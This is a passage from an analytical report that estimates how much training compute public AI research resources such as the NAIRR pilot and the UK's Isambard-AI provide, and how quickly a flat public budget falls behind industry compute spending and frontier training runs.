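Denain and Wu's figures are assumptions, not measurements. Outsiders can rarely check them because, as CSET notes, most developers of large models haven't disclosed how much compute they used or how long training took. Replacing 40 per cent with 25 per cent, the middle of Denain and Wu's range for the main phase, would cut every total by three-eighths.

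Monitoring data from shared clusters usually doesn't measure u. *The National Research Platform* (2025) reports that average GPU utilisation on an American academic cluster rose from 21.5 to 31.4 per cent after its operators introduced reservations for one type of GPU. Monitoring software typically records how much of the time a GPU is busy, and a busy GPU can still be working well below its peak speed.

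British operators often have records of what users reserved but not of how much useful work they did, according to interviews with seven British computing and funding organisations in *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026). Charging users for reserved time also encourages them to ask for more than they need. At Ai2, some researchers held GPUs with jobs that did nothing, so they could start work immediately when they needed to. A fully occupied machine may therefore be doing much less training than its records suggest.

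### Failures and maintenance

In most large training runs, the chips work in step and regularly exchange results, so one failure can stop them all. The developer then restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and loses any work done since. If each chip fails on average once every m hours, independently of the others, a run on N chips stops about every m/N hours.

For example, suppose a chip fails once in five years, or 43,800 hours. A run on 608 chips would stop about every three days, and a run on 5,448 chips about every eight hours. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour and needs half an hour to restart, each failure wastes about an hour. The smaller run loses between 1 and 2 per cent of its time and the larger one about 12 per cent. The failure rate is invented, but because runs on larger clusters stop more often, a loss measured on a small cluster can't be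 applied directly to a large one.

Planned maintenance also takes time, and long jobs interfere with it. When Ai2 let users protect their jobs from interruption, its on-call engineers spent most of their response time negotiating the shutdown of jobs on machines with known faults.

Users also lose time to their own mistakes, and r should include an allowance for this. NAIRR's *Generalized Resource Estimation*, a guide for applicants, suggests adding 20 to 30 per cent for retries, debugging and other overheads early in a project. A team with an award of 1 million GPU-hours that needs a 25 per cent margin can plan for 800,000 hours of successful work.

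### Old and mixed hardware

Chips become less useful for large models as they age, even though their rated speed stays the same. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, has about an eighth of the H100's 16-bit speed. Bede, a machine shared by several universities in northern England, has both V100s and newer Grace Hopper chips, which combine an H100-class GPU with a CPU. In August 2026 the V100s had spare capacity while the newer chips had too many users, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026). Counting the V100s' full peak speed for six years would therefore overstate what they contribute to AI training.

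Adding old chips to a training run can slow it down. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, the faster ones wait for the slowest at each step. Bridges-2, a supercomputer in Pittsburgh, has 80 H100s and 264 V100s. Splitting a run equally across all 344 would give the speed of only 43 H100s, about half that of the 80 H100s alone. Dividing the work in proportion to speed could in theory raise this to about 113, but the chips also differ in memory and network speed.

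Chips from different manufacturers are even harder to combine, because they need different software. The UK's AI Research Resource has Nvidia chips in Bristol and Intel chips in Cambridge, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) that AMD chips would be added. For a large training run, these are separate machines. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises applicants to choose one machine unless their project specifically needs several sites.

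### The largest single run

The compute available to one run is

C(run) = N × s × u × f × T

where N is the number of compatible chips on one fast network, s is the peak speed of each chip, f is the share of time not lost to failures, and T is the length of the run in seconds. If u comes from the full calendar length of an earlier run, it already covers stoppages and f is 1.

Isambard-AI, the UK's largest public AI machine, has 5,448 Grace Hopper chips on a single network, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The university advertises "over 21 exaflops of AI performance" (an exaflop here is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). That matches the chips' 8-bit speed with sparsity, so the dense 16-bit speed is a quarter as high, about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation with no further losses, a 100-day run on the whole machine would provide

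5.4 × 10¹⁸ × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about nine-tenths of the compute used to train GPT-4. Over six years, the same machine would provide about 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for 19 GPT-4-scale training runs. A single model trained with 19 times GPT-4's compute would occupy the machine for all six years.

A developer could extend a run beyond 100 days, but a longer run leaves its hardware and training methods further behind newer ones. Public programmes also set deadlines. NAIRR pilot projects must use their computing time within 12 months, and large British projects get 6 or 12 months.

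### The NAIRR pilot in 2024

According to CSET's assessment of the NAIRR pilot, the Summit supercomputer supplied 87.5 per cent of the pilot's 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s from about 27,500 GPUs. Two other supercomputers, Frontera and Delta, supplied about 4.5 and 4 per cent. The rest came from Lonestar6, a smaller supercomputer, and from two collections of specialised AI hardware, Neocortex and the Argonne AI Testbed.

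The table gives CSET's training times at full utilisation, for Gemini Ultra as well as GPT-4, and the same results at 40 per cent, in days:

| | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All six sites, full utilisation | 153 | 64 |
| All six sites, 40% utilisation | 383 | 160 |
| Summit alone, full utilisation | 175 | 73 |
| Summit alone, 40% utilisation | 438 | 183 |
| Developer's own run | 100 | 95 |

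At full utilisation, the pilot appears to roughly match the developers' training times. At 40 per cent, it would need nearly four times as long as Google took to train Gemini Ultra and 1.7 times as long as OpenAI took to train GPT-4. CSET concluded that models of this size could be trained "a few times per year". That holds at full utilisation, but at 40 per cent the combined machines could train GPT-4 about twice a year and could not quite finish training Gemini Ultra once in a year.

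Even these times are optimistic, because only part of Delta and Lonestar6 was open to the pilot. The total also includes about 27,500 ordinary processors, which companies rarely use to train AI models. CSET didn't check in detail whether each machine had enough memory, and it warned that AI training can be hard to scale up on supercomputers built for other kinds of science. Projects on Summit had to need at least a fifth of the machine, and a project that received exactly a fifth would have taken two and a half years to train GPT-4 at 40 per cent utilisation.

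Counting the pilot as about 3,800 H100s instead of CSET's 5,000 doesn't affect the training times, which CSET calculated directly from FLOP/s. But it reduces the pilot's estimated size from one-seventieth to about one-ninetieth of the H100s Meta planned to have.

By January 2026 the pilot had newer chips, but its largest machine was smaller than before. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,360 H100-class GPUs at five centres and no longer includes Summit. The largest group is the 608 on Vista, a machine in Texas. Using all 608 for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation would yield 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's training compute and less than a fifth of what Summit could have supplied. Pooling all five centres would roughly double that figure, but only if one run could work across networks in different states.

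### What sharing leaves for one project

All these calculations assume that one project gets a whole machine, but a public machine serves hundreds of projects. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) reports that Bridges-2 supported 1,360 research and education projects in about a year.

The NAIRR pilot's project counts give a rough estimate of the average project's share of the GPUs. Allen and Taufer count about 900 research teams and educators over two and a half years, and NSF counts more than 800 research projects since 2024. These figures imply roughly 320 to 360 new projects a year. If each project lasted a year and the 1,360 H100-class GPUs were divided equally, each would have about four. That is no more than a typical academic in the 2024 survey could already use, although an H100 is faster than many of those chips. The estimate leaves out the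 pilot's older GPUs and donated cloud time, which would raise the average, and the machines' other users, who would lower it.

The pilot's rules did not require it to divide time equally. Its 2024 guidance set no upper limit on requests, so in principle one project could have asked for an entire machine. All of Vista, for example, would be about 160 times the average share. But reviewers and the computing centres can reduce a request before approving it.

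Britain's Isambard-AI can supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours a year (5,448 chips × 8,760 hours). *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), from the government's AI investment fund, Sovereign AI, reports over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Start-ups alone therefore requested about 1.4 years of the machine's entire capacity. The average request was about 335,000 hours. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* says the fund's companies can receive 1 million hours, about three times that average.

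These are requests, and applicants who expect cuts may ask for more than they need. But every call for access to Isambard-AI in its first year was also oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a government-commissioned evaluation that found sufficient capacity during the period studied, but also signs that capacity was beginning to limit demand.

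The largest request the published rules allow is 1.4 million GPU-hours, in the *AI open access call* (2026) for AI projects in science. At the other end, UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, offers 10,000 hours through a smaller scheme. The table converts these amounts into FLOP, at 40 per cent utilisation except in the first two rows:

| Amount of Isambard-AI | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4's training compute |
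|---|---|---|
| One year at the advertised speed | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 32 |
| One year at dense 16-bit speed | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 8.1 |
| One year at 40% utilisation | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Whole machine for 100 days | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 |
| Largest open-access request | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.1 |
| Average start-up request | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.02 |
| UKRI's smaller scheme | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.0007 |

The largest open-access request is about four times the average start-up request, but only 3 per cent of the machine's yearly hours. Training GPT-4 would take about 14.7 million hours at 40 per cent utilisation, nearly twice the 8 million available to all projects in the call. A team with the maximum award might not be able to use it all at once, because the call imposes usage quotas over each project's lifetime.

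American limits can be more generous. Under the US Department of Energy Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*, a project can request up to 10 per cent of the hours available on Frontier, the largest supercomputer listed, and up to 24 per cent of those on the GPU part of Perlmutter. These percentages apply to the hours offered through the ALCC programme, so they may be smaller shares of the machines' total time.

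Counting jobs can make a shared machine look less suited to large runs than it is. On the cluster in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), 95 per cent of jobs asked for a single GPU, but the larger jobs took a disproportionate share of GPU time. The larger jobs also waited longer to start, which may have discouraged other users from submitting them. To estimate r, the analyst needs the distribution of GPU-hours or, failing that, the largest permitted award.

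A government can override the normal limits. The British call lets officials pause ordinary projects for high-priority work or urgent national needs. Reserving all of Isambard-AI for 100 days for one run near GPT-4's scale would use 13.1 million GPU-hours, more than the call offered to all its projects together.

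## Choosing and projecting the industry figure

The industry figure can cover one training run, a developer's research, everything a developer spends on computing, or the data centres that the largest technology companies build. In 2024 the largest of these figures was more than 600 times the smallest.

### Four comparators

The final training run produces the version of a model that a company releases. Research compute also includes compute for experiments, synthetic data and models the company never releases. A developer's whole compute bill also covers inference (running finished models for users). Capital spending pays for data centres that serve AI developers and many other customers.

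The table sets each of these against the NAIRR plan's 375 million dollars a year. Industry figures are in billions of dollars.

| Comparator | 2024 | Public budget as a share | 2026 | Public budget as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run of one large OpenAI model | 0.39 | 96% | 2 to 4.8 | 8 to 19% |
| OpenAI's research compute | 5 | 7.5% | 25 | 1.5% |
| OpenAI's whole compute bill | 6.8 | 5.5% | 50 | 0.75% |
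| Capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 250 | 0.15% | 730 | 0.05% |

OpenAI's 2024 figures come from Epoch AI, and the 0.39 billion is the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5, a large model OpenAI trained that year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The table assigns half of that to research because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates a roughly even split between research and inference for 2025.

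The cost of a final run in 2026 is a guess, and two methods give different figures. Training costs have been growing about 3.5-fold a year, and two years of that growth would raise GPT-4.5's cost to 4.8 billion dollars. If final runs instead still take a tenth of research compute, and the largest model takes four-fifths of that tenth, as in 2024, the cost would be 2 billion dollars.

The capital spending figure is the midpoint of the companies' own guidance. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for 2026 at 720 to 740 billion dollars as of October. It also reports that they spent over 210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent of their total for 2024, which implies that the 2024 total was about 250 billion.

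As a check from a second developer, Anthropic's share-sale prospectus puts the company's compute costs at 8.95 billion dollars for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Half a year of the NAIRR budget is about 3 per cent of that. If OpenAI also gave two-thirds of its compute to research in 2026, the public share in the table's second row would fall from 1.5 to 1.1 per cent.

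All these shares compare spending in dollars and assume that the whole 375 million goes on computing, which overstates the programme's share. Ignoring inflation slightly understates it, because at 3 per cent a year the plan's annual budget would be about 420 million in 2026 dollars.

If the programme rents its computing, capital spending needs another adjustment to make it comparable with a year's rent, because a data centre provides several years of use. In Epoch AI's model of a gigawatt site, a year of use costs about 22 per cent of the initial outlay. At that rate, the 730 billion dollars builds computing worth about 160 billion a year, and 375 million in rent is 0.23 per cent of that annual figure. The four comparators also overlap. Microsoft owned the data centres OpenAI used in 2024, so adding OpenAI's compute bill to Microsoft's capital spending would count the same machines twice.

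The right industry figure depends on the question. The cost of a final training run is relevant to whether a programme could train a particular model if it already knew how. Research compute is better for judging whether the programme could develop such a model itself. A company's total compute bill includes serving customers, which a research programme mostly doesn't do, so comparing against it understates the programme's size as a research effort. Capital spending suits questions about a country's total computing capacity.

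"One developer" could also mean a smaller company than OpenAI. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent 141 million dollars on research compute and Z.ai spent 216 million over recent 12-month periods. The NAIRR plan's annual budget is larger than the two combined. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on cyber tasks, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Z.ai has probably increased its spending since mid-2025, when the period in its accounts ended. Still, a budget that is tiny compared with OpenAI's could pay for a competitive developer if the government gave all of it to one team.

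### How Epoch AI isolates the final runs

OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of its training runs, so Epoch AI started with press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. The documents listed 3 billion dollars for training compute, 1.8 billion for inference and 1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted 2 billion of research compute for 2024, which brought research and training to 5 billion. If it had assumed three years, the total would be 6 billion, and the final training runs' share of it would be about 8 per cent instead of 10.

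Next, Epoch AI listed the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. This window starts and ends a quarter later than the spending period, to allow for the delay between training a model and releasing it.

It estimated GPT-4.5's cost from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the rental price. Its ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour. The cluster size comes partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives

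63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

For the other models, Epoch AI converted estimates of training FLOP into dollars. GPT-4o, for instance, probably took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run in the middle of that range would cost only about 33 million dollars at 40 per cent utilisation and the same rental price. One large model therefore accounts for most of the 500 million dollars.

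The other 4.5 billion dollars is the total minus the cost of the final runs. Epoch AI has no direct measurement of OpenAI's experiments, so any error in the cost of GPT-4.5 changes this remainder too. But the conclusion that final runs are a minority of the total is fairly safe, because even with all three of GPT-4.5's inputs at the top of their ranges, the run would cost 1.2 billion dollars, about a quarter of the total.

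Leaked accounts provide a partial check. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports research and development spending of 7.81 billion dollars in 2024, which is enough to cover 5 billion of compute as well as staff. The 2025 accounts fit less well. That year, OpenAI paid Microsoft 10.59 billion from its research budget. If all of that was for compute, research used well over half of the 16 billion dollars that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing, and the even split understates research's share.

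Denain and Wu used the method to estimate the final runs' share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Each repetition used the same utilisation rate and rental price for every model, because those conditions tend to affect a whole market at once. Drawing separate values for each model would have let the errors average out and made the result look more certain than it is.

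A company behind the frontier, as a public programme would be, might need fewer experiments because it can learn from what others publish or train on their models' outputs. MiniMax's higher share seems to support this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Much of MiniMax's share also depends on an uncertain estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02, and without the Hailuo models the share falls to about 12 per cent. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. A programme that wants to reproduce an existing model should therefore budget for more than the final run, but nobody has shown how much more.

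### Who holds the rest of the compute

Capital spending is a poor stand-in for frontier training, because most AI chips do other work. Epoch AI estimates how much computing each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
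| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but data centres take time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share is then 38 or 51 per cent, respectively.

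Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their frontier laboratories use only part of it. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Some of the remaining capacity goes to smaller developers and to companies that run open-weight models or work on biology and robotics.

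Final training runs use a very small share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI had about 11 per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide. If half of that went to research, and a tenth of research compute went to final runs as in 2024, OpenAI's final runs used about 0.5 per cent of the total. An estimate that divides a public budget by sector-wide spending and calls the result a share of "frontier training" would therefore be too low by a large factor.

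Ownership of the largest machines is another way to estimate the public share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) examined a database of large AI computing systems. Companies control about 80 per cent of the capacity, according to a newsletter summary of the study, Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*. That leaves about 20 per cent for governments, universities and any machines they share with companies. Pilz and colleagues found that Britain, Germany and Japan, which have long had strong public supercomputing, now play marginal roles.

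The public share of 20 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent in the first table. It covers every government's machines, including ones they bought years earlier, whereas the NAIRR figure covers one year of one programme's budget. The database can include only systems that researchers know about, so if companies conceal more of their machines than governments do, the true public share is below 20 per cent. Ownership also doesn't show who uses a machine, since many systems are available remotely through cloud services.

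The share has probably fallen since the study appeared in 2025, because the world's total AI compute roughly tripled that year. Individual public machines are small compared with industry's capacity. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips equal about 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and the NAIRR pilot's 1,360 H100-class GPUs equal less than 0.1 per cent.

### Why investment totals mislead

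Some estimates compare public compute budgets with total private investment in AI. Investment figures are easy to find, but they measure the money investors put into companies, and much of it may not pay for computing for years, or ever.

Money raised is an especially poor measure of compute spending in Anthropic's case. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised 141 billion dollars and still had 131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus. Its revenue of 16.3 billion dollars in the first half of 2026 was nearly twice its compute bill. Treating the money raised as compute spending would therefore include money Anthropic hadn't spent and leave out compute that customers had paid for.

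Investment totals also leave out most of what Google and Meta spend, because those companies pay for data centres from their own income and borrowing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out that Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Adding their investments to their capital spending could therefore count the same dollar twice, once when Anthropic receives it and again when Amazon spends Anthropic's payment on chips. Because these errors go in opposite directions, no standard correction converts investment into compute.

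Anthropic's purchase commitments total about 800 billion dollars, according to Tom's Hardware, but this doesn't show how much it will spend in a given year, because the contracts run as late as 2036 and Anthropic can cancel some of them. Cash burn, which is how much more a company spends than it takes in, is also a poor measure of compute spending. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* reports that OpenAI expects to burn 45 billion dollars in 2026. That is close to its planned compute bill of 50 billion, but the match is a coincidence because revenue reduces cash burn and salaries increase it.

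### What the growth rates measure

An industry figure for 2026 is out of date by the time a programme buys its second or third machine, so the analyst has to project it. Epoch AI publishes most of the relevant growth rates, and they describe different things:

| Quantity | Growth per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute, since 2020 | 5× | FLOP used to train one leading language model |
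| Training cost | 3.5× | Dollars spent on one such run |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | Computing power at one site |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | New computing power worldwide |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | about 1.7× | Dollars, including buildings |
| Price-performance, since 2023 | 1.49× | FLOP/s per dollar |

(The data centre rate converts the doubling time of seven months in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.)

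The rates are roughly consistent with one another. Spending 3.5 times as much on chips that provide 1.49 times as much compute for the money gives 5.2 times the compute, close to the observed 5. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales by 1.49 gives growth in chip spending of about 1.7-fold a year, the same rate as capital spending.

Training compute has grown faster than chip sales because leading developers have taken a growing share of the world's chips and some training runs last longer. Developers' spending on compute has also grown faster than the market. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold.

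### How fast a flat budget falls behind

A flat budget buys more computing every year because chips improve. If price-performance grows by a factor of 1.49 a year and the industry quantity grows by a factor g, the public share after t years is

R(t) = R(0) × (1.49 / g)^t

The programme's share shrinks by a factor of about 3.4 each year (5 / 1.49) when compared with the frontier training run, where g is 5, and by about 1.7 (2.5 / 1.49) when compared with all chips sold, where g is 2.5. Over six years, the frontier run grows 15,625-fold (5⁶) and chip sales grow about 244-fold (2.5⁶), while the compute that a flat budget buys grows about 11-fold (1.49⁶).

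| Comparator | Loss per year | Loss over six years | Loss over six years at 40% price-performance growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | 3.4× | 1,400× | 2,100× |
| AI chips sold | 1.7× | 22× | 32× |

The last column uses the lower growth rate in price-performance that results from removing the GB300's 4-bit gain. This rate better matches chip sales, because Epoch AI measures those at 8-bit precision. Six annual instalments also span only five years, over which the losses at 1.49 are about 430-fold and 13-fold.

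These factors apply to a comparison in compute. A comparison in dollars should leave out price-performance, because a company's dollars also buy better chips over time. The cost of a training run then grows 3.5-fold a year relative to a flat budget, which is nearly the same result as for compute.

A public programme's budget can quickly become small relative to industry spending. Anthropic spent 433 million dollars on compute in 2023, the year the NAIRR Task Force published its plan, and the plan's 375 million a year was equal to 87 per cent of that. You reports that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to 40 billion a year, of which 375 million is less than 1 per cent.

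To keep its share of new chips, the programme would have to increase its budget by about 68 per cent a year. Starting from 375 million dollars, the sixth instalment would be 5 billion and the six-year total about 12 billion, compared with the planned 2.25 billion. Keeping up with the frontier run would cost about 160 billion dollars in the sixth year alone.

### Can the trend continue?

Companies would also struggle to pay for that growth. If the cost of a final run rose 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4.5's 390 million dollars in 2024, one run in 2030 would cost about 720 billion dollars. That is roughly the total capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan for 2026. Epoch AI writes on its dashboard that its trends "appear set to continue through 2030", but is more doubtful in its May 2026 article on frontier laboratories.

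Epoch AI argues in that article that leading developers can grow faster than the chip supply only until they have taken most of it. Suppose two developers together have 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

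If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year for three years and then slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate of chip sales, a flat budget would fall behind by a factor of about 180 over six years. That is a more defensible central case than the factor of 1,400 implied by six years of fivefold growth, although the date of the slowdown is a guess.

Companies may run short of money sooner. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (what is left after capital spending) of minus 45.2 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, compared with plus 36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Alphabet and Meta are raising large sums from investors to fill the gap. Supply can also limit spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by 5 billion dollars because outside providers delivered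 late. SpaceX, by contrast, plans to raise its capital spending from 88 billion dollars in 2026 to 278 billion in 2027.

Growth in chip sales has already slowed once, from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations.

Developers can also change how they divide their compute between final training runs and research. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though Epoch AI expected OpenAI's spending on research compute to rise from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to 9 billion in 2025. That year, a public programme would have moved closer to the compute of OpenAI's latest final run while falling behind its research compute. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

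Published forecasts differ from a simple continuation of the trend. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario of very rapid AI progress, assumes that the leading company will use about 20 per cent of its compute for training runs and 35 per cent for experiments. Training runs would then use more than 20 times as much compute as in 2024. Reaching that level in 2027 would require growth of at least 2.7-fold a year, well below the fivefold trend. The forecast covers all of the company's training runs, so the largest single run could grow at a different rate.

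Companies' own plans change too quickly to be a reliable basis for a projection. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of 600 billion dollars in February 2026, but the figure in its July presentation was 856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). A projection based on the February plan would have been 30 per cent too low within five months.

The fivefold trend is also least certain for the newest models. After early 2025, Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models, because their developers keep the details private. No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for GPT-6 Astra or the other leading closed models of 2026. The analyst can either extend the trend to 2026 or work backwards from a developer's compute bill, as in the first table. For OpenAI, the two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of 2.4.

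## A six-year programme worked through, and a published estimate corrected

Suppose a programme spends the NAIRR plan's 2.25 billion dollars in three instalments of 750 million, at years 0, 2 and 4. Year 0 is the start of 2026, because the hardware prices come from the end of 2025. The projection counts the work the machines do up to the end of year 6.

### The inputs

The programme spends 60 per cent of each instalment on accelerators, which assumes that host laboratories provide the buildings and pay most of the running costs. If it spent 40 per cent, as in the central budget, it would get a third less computing.

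For the starting price, the projection uses Epoch AI's average for the accelerators sold in the last quarter of 2025, 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. An H100's peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16 bits is 1.58 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second, so one H100-equivalent costs

(1.58 × 10¹⁶) / (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ $11,300

An actual H100 cost about 26,000 dollars, but by then most buyers had moved to chips that do more work per dollar.

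Price-performance then grows by 49 per cent a year. A longer comparison gives the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016, and 37-fold growth over nine years is 49 per cent a year. But the P100 had no tensor cores, so some of that growth was a one-off gain from adding them.

The calculation assumes that the machines start work on the day the programme buys them, run at 40 per cent utilisation and are used only to train models. It also treats the budget as 2025 dollars, although the plan used 2022 dollars. Adjusting for inflation of 3 per cent a year would raise the compute estimates by about 9 per cent.

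| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instalment ($ million) | 750 | 750 | 750 | 2,250 |
| Spent on accelerators ($ million) | 450 | 450 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Price per H100-equivalent ($) | 11,300 | 5,100 | 2,300 | – |
| H100-equivalents bought | 40,000 | 88,000 | 196,000 | 324,000 |
| H100-equivalents in service | 40,000 | 128,000 | 324,000 | – |
| Peak speed of all machines (FLOP/s) | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | – |
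| Years of use for this instalment | 6 | 4 | 2 | – |
| Work done by this instalment (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 100-day run on all machines (FLOP) | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | – |

The last instalment buys 60 per cent of the capacity but provides only 40 per cent of the total computing, because that capacity is used for two years instead of six. Over its lifetime, the programme could perform as many operations as nearly 600 training runs the size of GPT-4's, or about 250 the size of Gemini Ultra's.

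The starting price is probably too low for a government, because Epoch AI's average includes the GB300's 4-bit speed and Google's low TPU prices. For Nvidia's main chips at 16 bits, an H100-equivalent cost about 16,200 dollars in late 2025, and price-performance grew by 38 per cent a year. With those inputs, the instalments buy about 28,000, 53,000 and 101,000 H100-equivalents, or 181,000 in all, and the lifetime total falls to 7.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A factor of 1.8 matters little in a comparison with industry, where the gaps are several hundredfold, but the lower figures are better for planning a particular model.

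### The programme beside existing machines

At year 0 the programme would have about ten times the capacity of the 2024 NAIRR pilot, and by year 4 about 85 times. If 150,000 researchers shared the year-4 machines equally, each would get about 19,000 H100-hours a year. This is well above the NAIRR plan's target for ordinary research, which was 1,000 hours on a four-GPU server, or 4,000 GPU-hours.

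The largest commercial sites are much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The first instalment would be 2.7 per cent of that. By year 4 the programme's combined machines would reach about 22 per cent of Colossus 2's present capacity, but this understates industry's lead because it compares the programme in year 4 with a commercial site today. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which is year 2 of the programme. The public machines would then have 3.5 per cent of Hyperion's capacity.

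Industry spent about 60 billion dollars on chips in the last quarter of 2025, according to the summed figures in Epoch AI's price-performance data. At that rate, industry would take about two days to spend the 1.35 billion dollars that the programme would spend on accelerators over six years.

A 100-day run on the first instalment's machines would use 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 6.5 times GPT-4's training compute. That is roughly half of what OpenAI may have used for GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI's central estimates of that run's chips and length give 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. By year 4, the programme could do a run with about four times GPT-4.5's training compute, but GPT-4.5 would then be five years old.

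Both runs would need all the machines to work as one cluster, which the NAIRR plan's cap of 200 million dollars per award would prevent. If 60 per cent of the largest award went to accelerators, a provider could buy about 10,600 H100-equivalents at year 0. A 100-day run would then reach 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1.7 times GPT-4's training compute. The same award at year 4 would allow a run with about 8.5 times GPT-4's training compute.

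### A published estimate of the same budget

An estimate published in 2024 also covered what the NAIRR's 2.25 billion dollars could buy and compared it with industry. For both sides, it assumed that the whole budget pays for computing, all the computing goes to large models, and training continues without a break for six years. In the model, this means a and r are 1 and T is six years. The author acknowledged that these assumptions were unrealistic and used them to compare the two sides' potential.

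The author made two separate calculations. The speed calculation estimates how many FLOP/s each side could buy. For the NAIRR, the author assumed a budget of $750 million for H100s every two years, with price-performance doubling every 2.07 years, the rate Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found for GPUs used in AI research. For industry, the author assumed that Meta, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent would buy as many H100s every two years as they did in 2023, at $30,000 per GPU.

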